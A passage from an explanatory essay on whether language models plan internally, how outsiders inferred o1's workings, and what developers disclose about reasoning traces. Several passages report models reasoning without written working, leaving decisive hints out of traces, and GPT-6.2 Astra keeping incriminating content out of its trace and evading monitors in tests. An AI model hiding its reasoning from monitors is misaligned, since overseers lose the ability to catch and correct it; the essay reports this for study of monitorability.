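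This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on the chosen move. But it covers only a few moves, in positions where one line of play is clearly best, and it doesn't show that the network compares that line with others. Saparov and colleagues cite the work as evidence of *shallow* search. Leela was also trained very differently from Xu and colleagues' models. It learned from games in which a tree search had already found good moves, and the positions required anything from no look-ahead to a great deal.

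### Harder problems with no written working

How far a model can plan without writing matters for safety because developers read reasoning traces to catch models that are preparing to do something harmful. A model that can't plan far without writing has to write out its longer plans, where people can read them. Xu and colleagues think their results support this kind of monitoring, but two reports from late 2026 are less reassuring.

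*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the institute's tests, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working. The problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for those earlier models could solve this way. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as pretraining makes them better at predicting text.

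A mathematics problem that takes a student 40 minutes, and normally far more than seven steps, may take a model fewer steps in sequence. The model may recall a theorem that the student has to derive, do several calculations at once, or recognise the type of problem and go straight to the method. Star graphs are designed to exclude these shortcuts, so a model could get much better at solving mathematics problems without writing out the steps and still be unable to follow a chain of ten arbitrary links.

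The two sets of findings are harder to reconcile if "ceiling" means a fixed limit. With the same three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o (August 2024) reached four steps and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached seven. Xu and colleagues stress how little depth increased from their small network to GPT-4o. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is larger, and if unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining, as Wang and colleagues found, the next models should plan more steps. Ordinary pretraining may resemble Saparov and colleagues' mixture, since people write about problems of every length and often include the steps.

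Changes to a model's design could also raise the limit. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that Astra passes each token through some of its layers several times before writing anything. OpenAI said it had limited this technique to keep the model's reasoning readable. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that repeating layers adds hidden computation much as making a model larger does, and doesn't by itself suppress the written reasoning.

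Xu and colleagues' small network still failed at four steps when they increased its layers from 8 to 32. The obstacle was discovering the method, and extra layers don't make a first success more likely. Repeated layers could matter more for a model that has already learned the method, because tracing a path means repeating the same operation. Xu and colleagues ran their tests before Astra came out, so the seven-step figure may already be out of date.

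## What outsiders could work out about OpenAI's o1

Most of the evidence so far comes from models whose parameters or full reasoning traces researchers could examine. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without giving researchers access to either. They had to infer from its price, speed and answers whether it was one model writing a long trace or an external search that called a model many times. They published their guesses at the time, so readers can now see which clues helped and which misled them.

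### The rumours about Q\*

Outsiders began guessing about o1 ten months before its release. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing about a powerful discovery. In Hetzner's retelling, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023), a secret project named Q\* (pronounced "Q star") had solved grade-school mathematics problems.

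The evidence about Q\* was thin. Language Log's *Q\* = Q + A\* ?* (2023) quotes a Wired article reporting that Reuters and the technology site The Information each based their claims about Q\*'s abilities on one unnamed source. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q\** covers a later report disputing that the board had received such a letter.

With little other information, people looked for clues in the name. In reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for the estimated value of taking an action in a given state, as in the tree-search formula earlier, and A\* is a search algorithm. Yann LeCun looked at who OpenAI had hired. "It is likely that Q\* is OpenAI attempts at planning," he wrote in a post quoted in Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project*, adding that OpenAI had more or less hired Noam Brown for that purpose. Brown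 had built programs that played poker and Diplomacy, and had said in June 2023 that he would try to make their methods general. Understanding AI guessed that Q\* combined a language model with the kind of search used in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016.

OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind had already made that combination a public goal. In June 2023, five months before the Q\* reports, its head, Demis Hassabis, told Wired that the company's coming Gemini model would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models (*Google DeepMind's CEO Says Its Next Algorithm Will Eclipse ChatGPT*, 2023). The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* lists tree search among the techniques and planning among the aims. Hassabis's remark made a similar project at OpenAI more plausible,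 but he was describing hopes for an unfinished Google product.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The company explained that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its reasoning trace productively. Two graphs showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, the American mathematics competition, rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI published a few full traces as examples and gave users only summaries of the rest.

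The announcement doesn't give the model's size or architecture, the training problems, how OpenAI rewarded answers, or how many times it ran the model to produce one reply. OpenAI (2024) updated the system card in December for the full version of o1, but the card's introduction is just as general about training.

OpenAI did describe using search outside the model in some of its tests. With a single attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts. For a programming olympiad, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming, generated many candidate programs and chose 50 per problem to submit. This earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submitting at random. OpenAI clearly had working software for sampling and selecting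 answers, so the question was whether it also used that software for customers' ordinary answers.

The jump from 74% to 93% is weak evidence that o1 was not already selecting its "single" answer from a large pool with a good scoring function. If it had been, another round of sampling and scoring should have added less. o1 could still have been running a shallow search.

### Four explanations

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist, set out four candidate explanations in a lecture. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, discusses them in his newsletter, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024):

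- **Sampling and checking:** the model writes many attempts, and a program or another model picks the good ones. OpenAI had published a version of this in 2021, in which a model wrote 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem and a second model chose among them.
- **Step-by-step reward models:** a second model scores each step of the reasoning instead of the finished answer. For a 2023 paper on this, OpenAI paid people to judge 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions.
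- **Tree search:** a program explores branching lines of reasoning, as AlphaZero explores moves.
- **Learned self-correction:** the model writes a single trace, and training has taught it to notice mistakes and change course.

OpenAI could have used any of these methods only in training, and the finished product would still have been one model writing one text. An outsider could hope to detect the methods only if they ran each time a customer asked a question, in which case they should have looked different.

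| Method at run time | Cost | Delay | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and checking | Grows with the number of attempts | About that of the slowest attempt, if they run side by side | Appears after the selection and reads like one attempt |
| Step-by-step scoring | Several candidates and their scores at every step | A pause at every step | Arrives a step at a time, with few visible mistakes |
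| Tree search | Grows with the number of branches | Depends on the search budget | Arrives late, without the discarded branches |
| Learned self-correction | Grows with the length of the trace | Grows with the length of the trace | Can appear word by word, mistakes and repairs included |

These predictions are hard to test cleanly in practice, because customers see the price of an answer but not what it cost OpenAI to produce. OpenAI also decided when text appeared and how much of it to show.

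### The case for a search at run time

ARC Prize, which runs a competition built on visual puzzles, published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) the day after the release. It speculated that OpenAI was "applying search or backtracking over the generated reasoning tokens at inference time". The early version, o1-preview, had taken 70 hours over 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes, or 140 times as long. But ARC Prize also gives average times per puzzle of 4.2 and 0.3 minutes, which is only 14 times as long. Usage limits and the number of requests sent at once can easily distort a total running time, so the 70 hours are poor evidence of how much work the model was doing.

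ARC Prize also noticed that OpenAI's graph resembled an earlier result from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He had asked GPT-4o for up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and checked each one, and his accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, much as o1's rose with the logarithm of computation. But ARC Prize acknowledged that any brute-force search can produce such a curve. A model that only writes longer traces might also produce one.

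About a week after the release, Valmeekam and colleagues published a guess about how o1 worked alongside the planning scores reported earlier, and said it was speculative. They thought o1 had learned the value of different reasoning traces from large amounts of synthetic data, and perhaps refined those values for each question by trying out continuations before selecting a trace. They compared this to AlphaGo, with traces in place of moves.

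Lambert's first account was the most detailed. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he wrote that o1 "is doing an online search for the user". He proposed that a single model wrote several candidates for each step, rated them and continued from the best. His main clues were the price, the lack of streaming (showing text as the model writes it), OpenAI's graph and the style of the published traces.

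OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1. The input price matched that of Anthropic's large Claude 3 Opus, but Lambert doubted that o1 was any bigger than GPT-4o. He concluded that the price must cover generating candidates that users didn't see. However, OpenAI had the only product of its kind on the market, so it could charge well above its costs.

A hidden search isn't needed to explain the bills. Valmeekam and colleagues paid 42 cents per task for o1-preview, which buys roughly 7,000 output tokens. Given their average waits of 40 to 111 seconds, that is about 60 to 175 tokens a second, a speed one model can reach while writing a single text. A search is still possible, because generating candidates side by side adds little delay and OpenAI could have left the rejected ones off the bill.

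The lack of streaming was a worse clue. Lambert argued that a service can't stream its output if it has to compare alternatives at every step. However, the o1 team held a question-and-answer session the day after the release, and Blaho's (2024) summary of it lists streaming among the planned features. o1 seems to have lacked streaming because it was an early product.

The published traces contain wrong turns and phrases such as "Wait, is that right". Lambert thought this would be odd for an ordinary language model, which tends to stick with its mistakes. Yet visible mistakes fit learned self-correction better than a search that discards bad steps. Lambert noticed this tension and described the traces as "rambling and wandering forward to an answer". The traces aren't enough to tell the two apart, since a developer can also write a search's failed branches into a trace, as Gandhi and colleagues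 did in their Countdown experiments.

### What OpenAI's researchers said

According to Blaho's summary, the o1 team said in the same session that o1 was a model trained to write long chains of thought before answering, not a "system". Lambert knew of the remark but thought it might be incomplete. His doubt was reasonable, because external search can use a single model, calling it many times to write candidates and score them.

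Later remarks are harder to reconcile with a search outside the trace. In October 2024, three o1 researchers gave a talk with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). When an audience member asked what it means technically for the model to think, Ahmed El-Kishky replied that it tries things out, gets some feedback and continues, "exploring within the context itself", meaning in the text it is writing. The speakers also said that, for now, the model determined how much computation to use on a question, whereas the surrounding program would determine this in a search with a fixed budget.

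In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Hunter Lightman, another of the researchers, described the moment that convinced him. His colleagues had just trained a model with the new method, and it beat every system they had built specifically for mathematics. Its traces showed it recognizing that it was stuck and stepping back to look for another approach. Lightman had not expected this from an autoregressive model, which suggests that the team had not programmed the backtracking into a search loop. In the same interview, Brown said AlphaGo's tree search suited Go but not poker, and contrasted it with o1's more general way of using extra time.

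Employees made these statements while promoting a product, and their interviewer acknowledged that there were limits on what they could say about how it worked. None of them described how OpenAI ran the model for customers. Still, the statements come from three separate occasions, support the same conclusion, and are specific enough to be stronger evidence than the price or the delay.

### A change of mind without new data

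By December 2024, Lambert had reversed his view. He argued that o1 wrote one long chain of thought with no search at run time, and that the only "search" happened during training, as reinforcement learning explored different ways of reasoning.

OpenAI had still not released a recipe, but Lambert's sense of what a simple method could do had changed. His own team had trained a model called Tülu 3 with rewards only for correct final answers. When they kept training it for much longer than was useful, the model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. So the behaviour that had looked like evidence of a search could come from training alone.

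He also found another way to explain OpenAI's graph. A researcher could give the model every problem many times, sort the attempts by length and plot the accuracy of each group. If longer attempts are more often correct, the curve rises with computation even though nothing controls the length of an attempt. The method needs attempts of every length for each problem, because otherwise the long group would mostly contain the hard problems.

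Lambert blamed his first reading partly on the build-up to the release, including the rumours about Q\* and Brown's work on search. He said he had taken OpenAI's communications at face value. A reader replied that he had done the same and reached the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI had said that o1 was a model and not a system. Since two careful people took the same statements literally and disagreed about whether o1 used search, the statements and o1's behaviour together were not enough to settle the question.

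### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described how it was trained. R1-Zero, the first version, had learned to check its work and try other approaches without a search program or scores for individual steps. It scored slightly higher on the 2024 AIME than o1 had with one attempt per problem.

This undercut the main reason for suspecting a search, the belief that a model writing one token after another couldn't revise its reasoning. Lambert had held that belief in September, and Lightman held it while working at OpenAI. After R1, an outsider who saw long delays, high bills and traces in which the model often revised its reasoning could explain them all with a method known to work.

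R1's results didn't prove that OpenAI had used that method. Similar scores can come from different training, and OpenAI had years of work on step-by-step scoring to draw on. Even Lambert's December account was more elaborate than R1-Zero's recipe, since he thought OpenAI had other models find where a failed trace went wrong and write a better continuation. DeepSeek's failure with tree search is weak evidence that OpenAI failed with it too. OpenAI could also have run tree searches during training and rewritten the results as single traces with the wrong turns left in. Customers couldn't have distinguished a model trained on those traces from one trained without tree search.

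The o1 that OpenAI sold in 2024 therefore probably answered by writing one long trace, but how it was trained is much less certain. Observers were right about what they could measure: o1 used far more computation than earlier models and adjusted the amount to the question. They were wrong to treat price and delay as direct evidence of how o1 worked, because both also reflected OpenAI's business decisions. The argument moved forward through what OpenAI's researchers chose to say and through evidence from models that other groups had trained, rather than through measurements of o1.

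## What developers disclose, what they withhold, and their reasons

OpenAI could have ended most of the guessing about o1 with a single paragraph. To work out how a model plans, an outsider would want to know five things from its developer:

- the architecture, because the layers each token passes through limit how much the model can work out before it writes anything
- the training data, and how far it overlaps with planning tests
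- the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, since a model rewarded for solving thousands of generated PDDL tasks has practised for the test
- whether the service runs a search, or samples several answers, before it replies
- the full reasoning trace

Much of what developers publish about a new model is in its *system card*, a document released with the model. The cards mainly cover safety and contain little about the items on this list.

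### The newest system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed results on jailbreaks, cyber attacks, the protection of teenagers and much else, but describes how the model was made in two short paragraphs. OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets", which it filtered, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. Through this training, OpenAI's models learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". OpenAI used almost the same words about o1 in 2024. This wording describes something like a search, but it would fit equally well the four-in-a-row players, whose deeper lookahead had little influence on their moves.

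The two paragraphs don't mention the architecture, the training tasks, the rewards or the repeated layers that Kahn reported, although these layers affect how much Astra can work out before writing. OpenAI has also become vaguer about data. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published ten weeks earlier, named three kinds of data source.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 opens by summarizing tests for dangerous capabilities and the resulting safeguards. According to the card, Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a planning result for one should carry over to the other outside restricted subjects such as biology. Version 5.2 followed in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely and concentrates on what is new, titled one section of his commentary "The Usual Model Training Summary" (Mowshowitz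 (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Companies do sometimes disclose what happens at run time. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers a Pro version that has the same parameters but uses "parallel test-time compute", meaning several simultaneous runs on one question. Outsiders spent months trying to work out whether o1 did this. The disclosure doesn't specify how many runs there are, or whether a program picks the best answer, takes a vote or has the model combine them. Someone testing GPT-5.5 Pro on Blocksworld would know that a model and some selection procedure produced the score, but not what the procedure contributed.

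### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of developers comes from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, who have scored their transparency since 2023. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each defined by a question such as "Is the compute provider disclosed?" The indicators cover the resources that go into a model (34), the model itself (30) and its use (36). Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, and all the companies had a chance to clarify their practices.

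The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Anthropic had lost 5 points since 2024, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI and met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met. The two it missed were on rewards for finding bugs and how long the company keeps data.

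The drop in the average exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 for the first time, making several stricter so that companies would get credit only for useful information, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also added four companies, all of which scored badly. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Some companies did stop disclosing some information, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

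OpenAI and Google scored zero on all four indicators about the model itself. The most basic is whether the developer discloses the model's size, components and architecture. Another is whether it discloses how much computation and time the model needs for a stated task on stated hardware. For o1, those figures would have been far better evidence than the price and the waiting time.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Wan and colleagues ask developers to measure and publish this overlap, but that might not be enough for planning. Their indicator covers the tests that the developer itself uses, which may not include a planning test. It also might not count training on generated tasks that resemble the test without matching it, and that kind of training is what matters for the large new tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study.

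None of the 100 indicators is specifically about search or repeated sampling at run time. A company could therefore score as well as IBM without disclosing whether its model wrote a plan in one run or a program chose the plan from a hundred attempts.

### Open weights and low scores

DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their models' parameters. Many of the disclosures the Index measures have little to do with planning, such as those about water use, government contracts and whistleblower protection. These two companies have been among the most useful for the study of planning. Most of the experiments on latent planning described earlier studied Alibaba's Qwen models, and DeepSeek published R1's traces and training method as well as its parameters.

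The table compares what DeepSeek has released about R1 with what OpenAI provides for Astra through its service and in the card's description of data and training.

| | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Not described | Public |
| Training data | "Diverse datasets" | Partly described, not released |
| Overlap with tests | Not described | Not adequately disclosed |
| Reinforcement learning | Named, without tasks or rewards | Method and rewards published |
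| Search at run time | Not described | Anyone can run the model without one |
| Reasoning trace | Hidden | Visible in full |

Anyone with the parameters of DeepSeek's R1 can measure how its activations change when the names in a Blocksworld task change. They can't look up how many Blocksworld tasks R1 saw in training, which is the evidence most needed in the dispute over recall. The same is true of Qwen. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which went online with the reports behind its scores, covered R1, Qwen 3, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, so the scores don't describe the newest systems.

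### From visible traces to summaries

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the start. Google at first let developers read the full reasoning of its early "thinking" models, and Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released that model in February 2025. In May 2025, Google replaced the traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries, and Anthropic began to summarise the longer traces of Claude 4. By 2026, withholding full traces was general practice. Research quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier describes the leading providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as concealing their models' reasoning to protect intellectual property and limit leaks (Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*).

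OpenAI now calls the hidden text "protected reasoning". Its September 2026 report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, defines this as "the model's internal record for working through a task". That definition is generous, because the text from the maze models whose traces broke the rules of A\*, and from the models that left a decisive hint out of their reasoning, would be a poor record of how those models reached their answers.

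In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with the later GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI's service also discards the hidden reasoning if a user edits an earlier message. This prevents an experiment that wouldn't require reading the reasoning, in which a researcher keeps the reasoning about one planning task, changes the task, and checks whether the model's plan follows the old reasoning or the new task.

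### Copying through outputs

When OpenAI announced o1, it gave three reasons for hiding the traces: user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the traces useful for monitoring. It now most often cites concerns about copying.

*Distillation* means prompting one model and training another on its answers. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller version of their own model. Developers object to *adversarial distillation*, in which someone distills their model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls reasoning traces a prime target because they show how a model reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also warns that a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

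O'Shei reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents the protection of exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. OpenAI benefits from this conclusion, so its experiment shouldn't settle the matter, but academic researchers have also treated copying from traces as a real risk. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that long traces make a model easier to copy.

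If exact traces are more instructive than summaries, the summaries omit something useful. What they omit may be only detail and length, but a researcher needs that detail to count abandoned branches in a search.

Developers can also defend against copying without hiding the trace. Savani and colleagues change the model's token probabilities so that the trace is much less useful for training but the model still performs well. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, modify the trace after the model has written it, to make it worse training material and to embed a hidden mark that could later identify a copy.

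With altered sampling, the visible text is still what the model wrote and read before it answered, so researchers could study it as a real, if unusual, trace. Counting the branches of a rewritten trace or deleting its paragraphs would reveal little about how the model planned, because the answer never depended on that wording. Users couldn't tell which method had been used unless they were told.

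### Readers and monitors

User experience is the weakest of OpenAI's reasons for withholding reasoning traces, but it has some merit. Traces can run to thousands of tokens and, as with R1-Zero, mix languages. Few people who want a travel itinerary want to read that. This is a good reason to show a summary first, but it doesn't explain why users can't see the full trace if they ask for it.

O'Shei argues that such users pay for the hidden tokens, and that an agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that something is going wrong in a long task. OpenAI does the monitoring itself, checking the full reasoning of its internal agents and running a separate monitoring system on customers' sessions whenever Astra uses tools. Customers then have to trust OpenAI to notice when an agent departs from its instructions and to judge the problem as they would.

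One argument for withholding reasoning traces is that it makes models easier to monitor. In 2024, OpenAI argued that a trace helps to catch bad intentions only if the model can write freely, so the company must not train it to sound polite or comply with policy. OpenAI also did not want to show customers traces that had not been shaped by such training. If traces were public, embarrassing passages would create pressure to train the model to write cleaner ones, and a model trained that way may behave as before but leave the behavior out of its traces.

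DeepSeek's experience suggests this pressure is real. R1's traces are public, and in training the company used a safety model to check them along with the answers, which is close to what OpenAI was worried about.

However, hiding the traces hasn't been enough to keep them informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its trace better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading monitors in some tests, and expects trace monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters.

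### Whether these reasons cover the method

A developer could keep every reasoning trace secret and still publish a page explaining how the model reaches its answers: whether it writes one trace or several, whether another program chooses among them, what kinds of tasks it was trained on, and what the rewards depended on.

Neither the risk of copying nor user experience is a reason to withhold a page describing the method. Distillation trains on a model's outputs, usually in large numbers, and the page would contain none, while users wouldn't have to read it.

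The monitoring argument supports disclosure. A company that hides its traces so that they stay honest has a particular reason to explain how it rewards them. Its central claim is that it doesn't train the traces to look good, and outsiders cannot check this if they can see neither the traces nor the rewards. In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", and a reader would like to know whether the graders ever saw the trace.

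Competition is the remaining reason, and it does apply to the training method. A developer may spend a great deal finding out which tasks and rewards work, and if it publishes the answer, rivals can use it for free. Reports of failures can help rivals too. When DeepSeek reported that tree search had not worked in its training, it may have saved other companies months of effort. It's reasonable for a company to keep its exact mixture of tasks, its graders and its unsuccessful experiments to itself.

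But the argument is weaker for more basic descriptions. The o1 team readily described o1 as a model and not a system, so OpenAI can't have regarded that as a vital secret. The disclosure about GPT-5.5 Pro is of the same kind. Since the R1 paper, competitors have known that rewarding correct answers can produce long, self-correcting traces, so confirming that a model learned this way would reveal very little. Saying whether training included PDDL tasks, or Blocksworld under any names, would also reveal very little, but it would help outsiders interpret a score like Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 tasks more than any further test they could run on obfuscated names.

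Companies may also have a less respectable motive for not disclosing overlap between training data and tests, since a planning score is more impressive if readers assume the model wasn't trained on similar problems. No public evidence shows that any developer reasons this way, but competition alone doesn't explain the silence, because disclosing the overlap would hardly help a rival build a better model.

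### What the law requires

Developers may not remain free to choose what they disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that California and the European Union have passed laws that mandate transparency about the risks of advanced AI. Most of these rules cover what a model might do and how its developer guards against it, not how the model works.

The EU comes closest to asking about planning. Its AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, which they can sign to show that they comply, includes a form for doing so. The form covers the architecture, the design of the training process and the reasons for the main choices. A full answer would provide much of the plain description that outsiders lack. However, developers have to give these details to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect trade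 secrets. The public gets only a summary of the training content. The summary lists broad categories and large sources, so it could show that a developer used synthetic data without revealing whether any of that data consisted of planning problems.

Signing the code has had little visible effect so far. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies.

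California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The report must summarise the risk assessment. If a model's ability to plan made it dangerous, the summary might mention the ability, but the developer wouldn't have to explain where it came from and could redact trade secrets. Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether any of it was synthetic. A developer could comply without disclosing whether it had trained its model on generated planning problems, even if it had used a million Blocksworld tasks.

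## What each kind of access would let an outsider establish

The law leaves most of the relevant evidence with the developers, so outsiders depend on the access each company grants. Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. Some companies also return full reasoning traces, and some let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Open-weight developers release the parameters, but few developers release complete training records. A small number of outsiders now work inside the companies. The table shows what outsiders can establish about the four claims with each kind of access.

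| Access | Valid plans | Search in the trace | Latent planning | External search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Can confirm or refute, with new tasks and a verifier | Can show that accuracy depends on reasoning, but not how | Can show that a model works out several steps unwritten, if its reasoning is really off | Can't tell it from one long run |
| Full traces | Add little | Can show whether the text is a search and, if researchers can edit it, whether the answer depends on it | Can show that a trace omits something, but not what happened instead | Can't rule it out, since a program may have picked the trace |
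| Fine-tuning | Shows what the model can learn, not what it could already do | Adds little | Measures how many unwritten steps the model can learn | Adds nothing |
| Parameters | Let anyone repeat the test with no hidden tools | Allow any edit to the trace | Can confirm it through interventions, but a failed attempt doesn't refute it | Show what the model does alone, not what the developer's service adds |
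| Training records | Show whether the tasks were new to the model | Show what the rewards encouraged | Show whether the developer trained for it | Show any search used in training |
| Work inside the company | All of the above, as far as the terms allow | All of the above | All of the above | Can confirm or refute it from the code that serves answers |

An outsider who sees only a model's answers can still learn something about latent planning from tasks like star graphs, where a model can't reliably name the first node without tracing the path. Having the parameters helps little in establishing whether a developer uses external search, because the search code isn't in them. Anyone can run DeepSeek-R1 without a search around it, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek's own website uses one.

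### Limits that studies have met

The four-in-a-row tournament shows how missing traces limit what outsiders can study. Chen and colleagues entered 27 models, counting some of them twice at different effort settings, and had to drop 13 from the analysis of reasoning because the services returned only summaries. The 13 include GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Of the 1,404 games, 312 were between two such models and contributed no traces. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn the other models' traces into search trees, but they couldn't build trees for GPT-5 itself. One closed model, Qwen3-Max, stayed in the analysis because Alibaba returns its full traces, which shows that a developer can share traces while keeping parameters private.

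The deletion experiment needed more than readable traces, because the researchers had to give an edited trace back to the model as its own reasoning. Gemini customers can return the reasoning with their next request but can't edit it, because Google sends it in encrypted form, as "thought signatures". Google's documentation also mentions customers who modify the conversation history, which might allow the task-swapping experiment that OpenAI's service prevents.

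In the star-graph study, Xu and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service but not GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's seven steps are only a lower bound. For every other language model they tested, fine-tuning did at least as well as solved examples in the prompt. It raised GPT-4o's result from four steps to five, but nobody outside OpenAI can find out what it would do for GPT-5.4.

The study also relied on OpenAI's setting for turning reasoning off. According to Google's documentation, customers can't disable reasoning on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the "minimal" setting on some smaller models doesn't guarantee that it is off. Researchers therefore can't run the star-graph test in its proper form on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that solved the most tasks in the comparison with classical planners. For the smaller models, they could use the token count Google reports with each answer to find and discard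 answers that followed hidden reasoning.

Closed services impose smaller restrictions too. Corrêa and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to 0.1 to keep randomness low, but GPT-5 accepted only 1.0. Each model attempted each task once, so some of the difference between GPT-5 and the others may come from its higher temperature.

Outsiders can't run interventions on a closed model without its developer's help. Hanna and Ameisen note that the first causal evidence for latent planning came from closed models, referring to Anthropic's work on Claude. They published the code for their own experiments on Qwen-3, so readers can rerun the "accountant" experiment. Readers would have to ask Anthropic to check the "rabbit" result in Claude.

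### What Gemini's "reasoning tokens" are

Corrêa and colleagues write that Gemini models "expose reasoning tokens", and they read those tokens to see which obfuscated domains Gemini 3.1 Pro had recognised. Chen and colleagues, however, list Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Corrêa and colleagues also tested, among the models that return only summaries. Google's documentation supports Chen and colleagues. It says that the model generates full thoughts and that customers pay for all of them, "despite only the summary being output from the API". A June 2026 copy of the page, Google's *Gemini thinking*, is closer to the date of the experiments and describes the summaries in the same words.

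Google Cloud's *Thinking* says that users of Agent Studio, a tool for trying out prompts, can "view the full thinking process", but later describes what they see there as summarised. Corrêa and colleagues used the official API in any case, so they almost certainly read summaries. The logs they plan to publish should confirm whether they did. If the returned text is much shorter than the reported number of reasoning tokens would suggest, it is a summary.

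Most of their finding holds even with summaries in place of full traces. They report that the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. A summary that names Sokoban is good evidence that the model recognised Sokoban. The evidence that it never identified the last four is weaker, since a summary can leave things out, but chance omissions are unlikely to explain why those names never appear. If the model had named a domain in all 45 of its traces, and each summary had only a one-in-ten chance of keeping the name, the chance that all 45 summaries dropped it would be 0.9^45, or just under 1%. The summaries also kept the names of the four domains the model did identify. The model may still have recognised a domain without writing so, but a full trace wouldn't exclude that either.

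The finding that Gemini reasons for longer about obfuscated tasks is also reliable, because the token counts cover the full reasoning. The summaries of that reasoning would not support claims about how the model searches, such as how many branches it tried before producing a plan.

### Whether non-disclosure keeps the question open

These limits suggest an argument that secrecy is what keeps the dispute about planning alive:

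1. A model's answers show whether its plans are valid, but not how it produced them.
2. Finding out how requires full traces, interventions on activations, or the code that runs the model.
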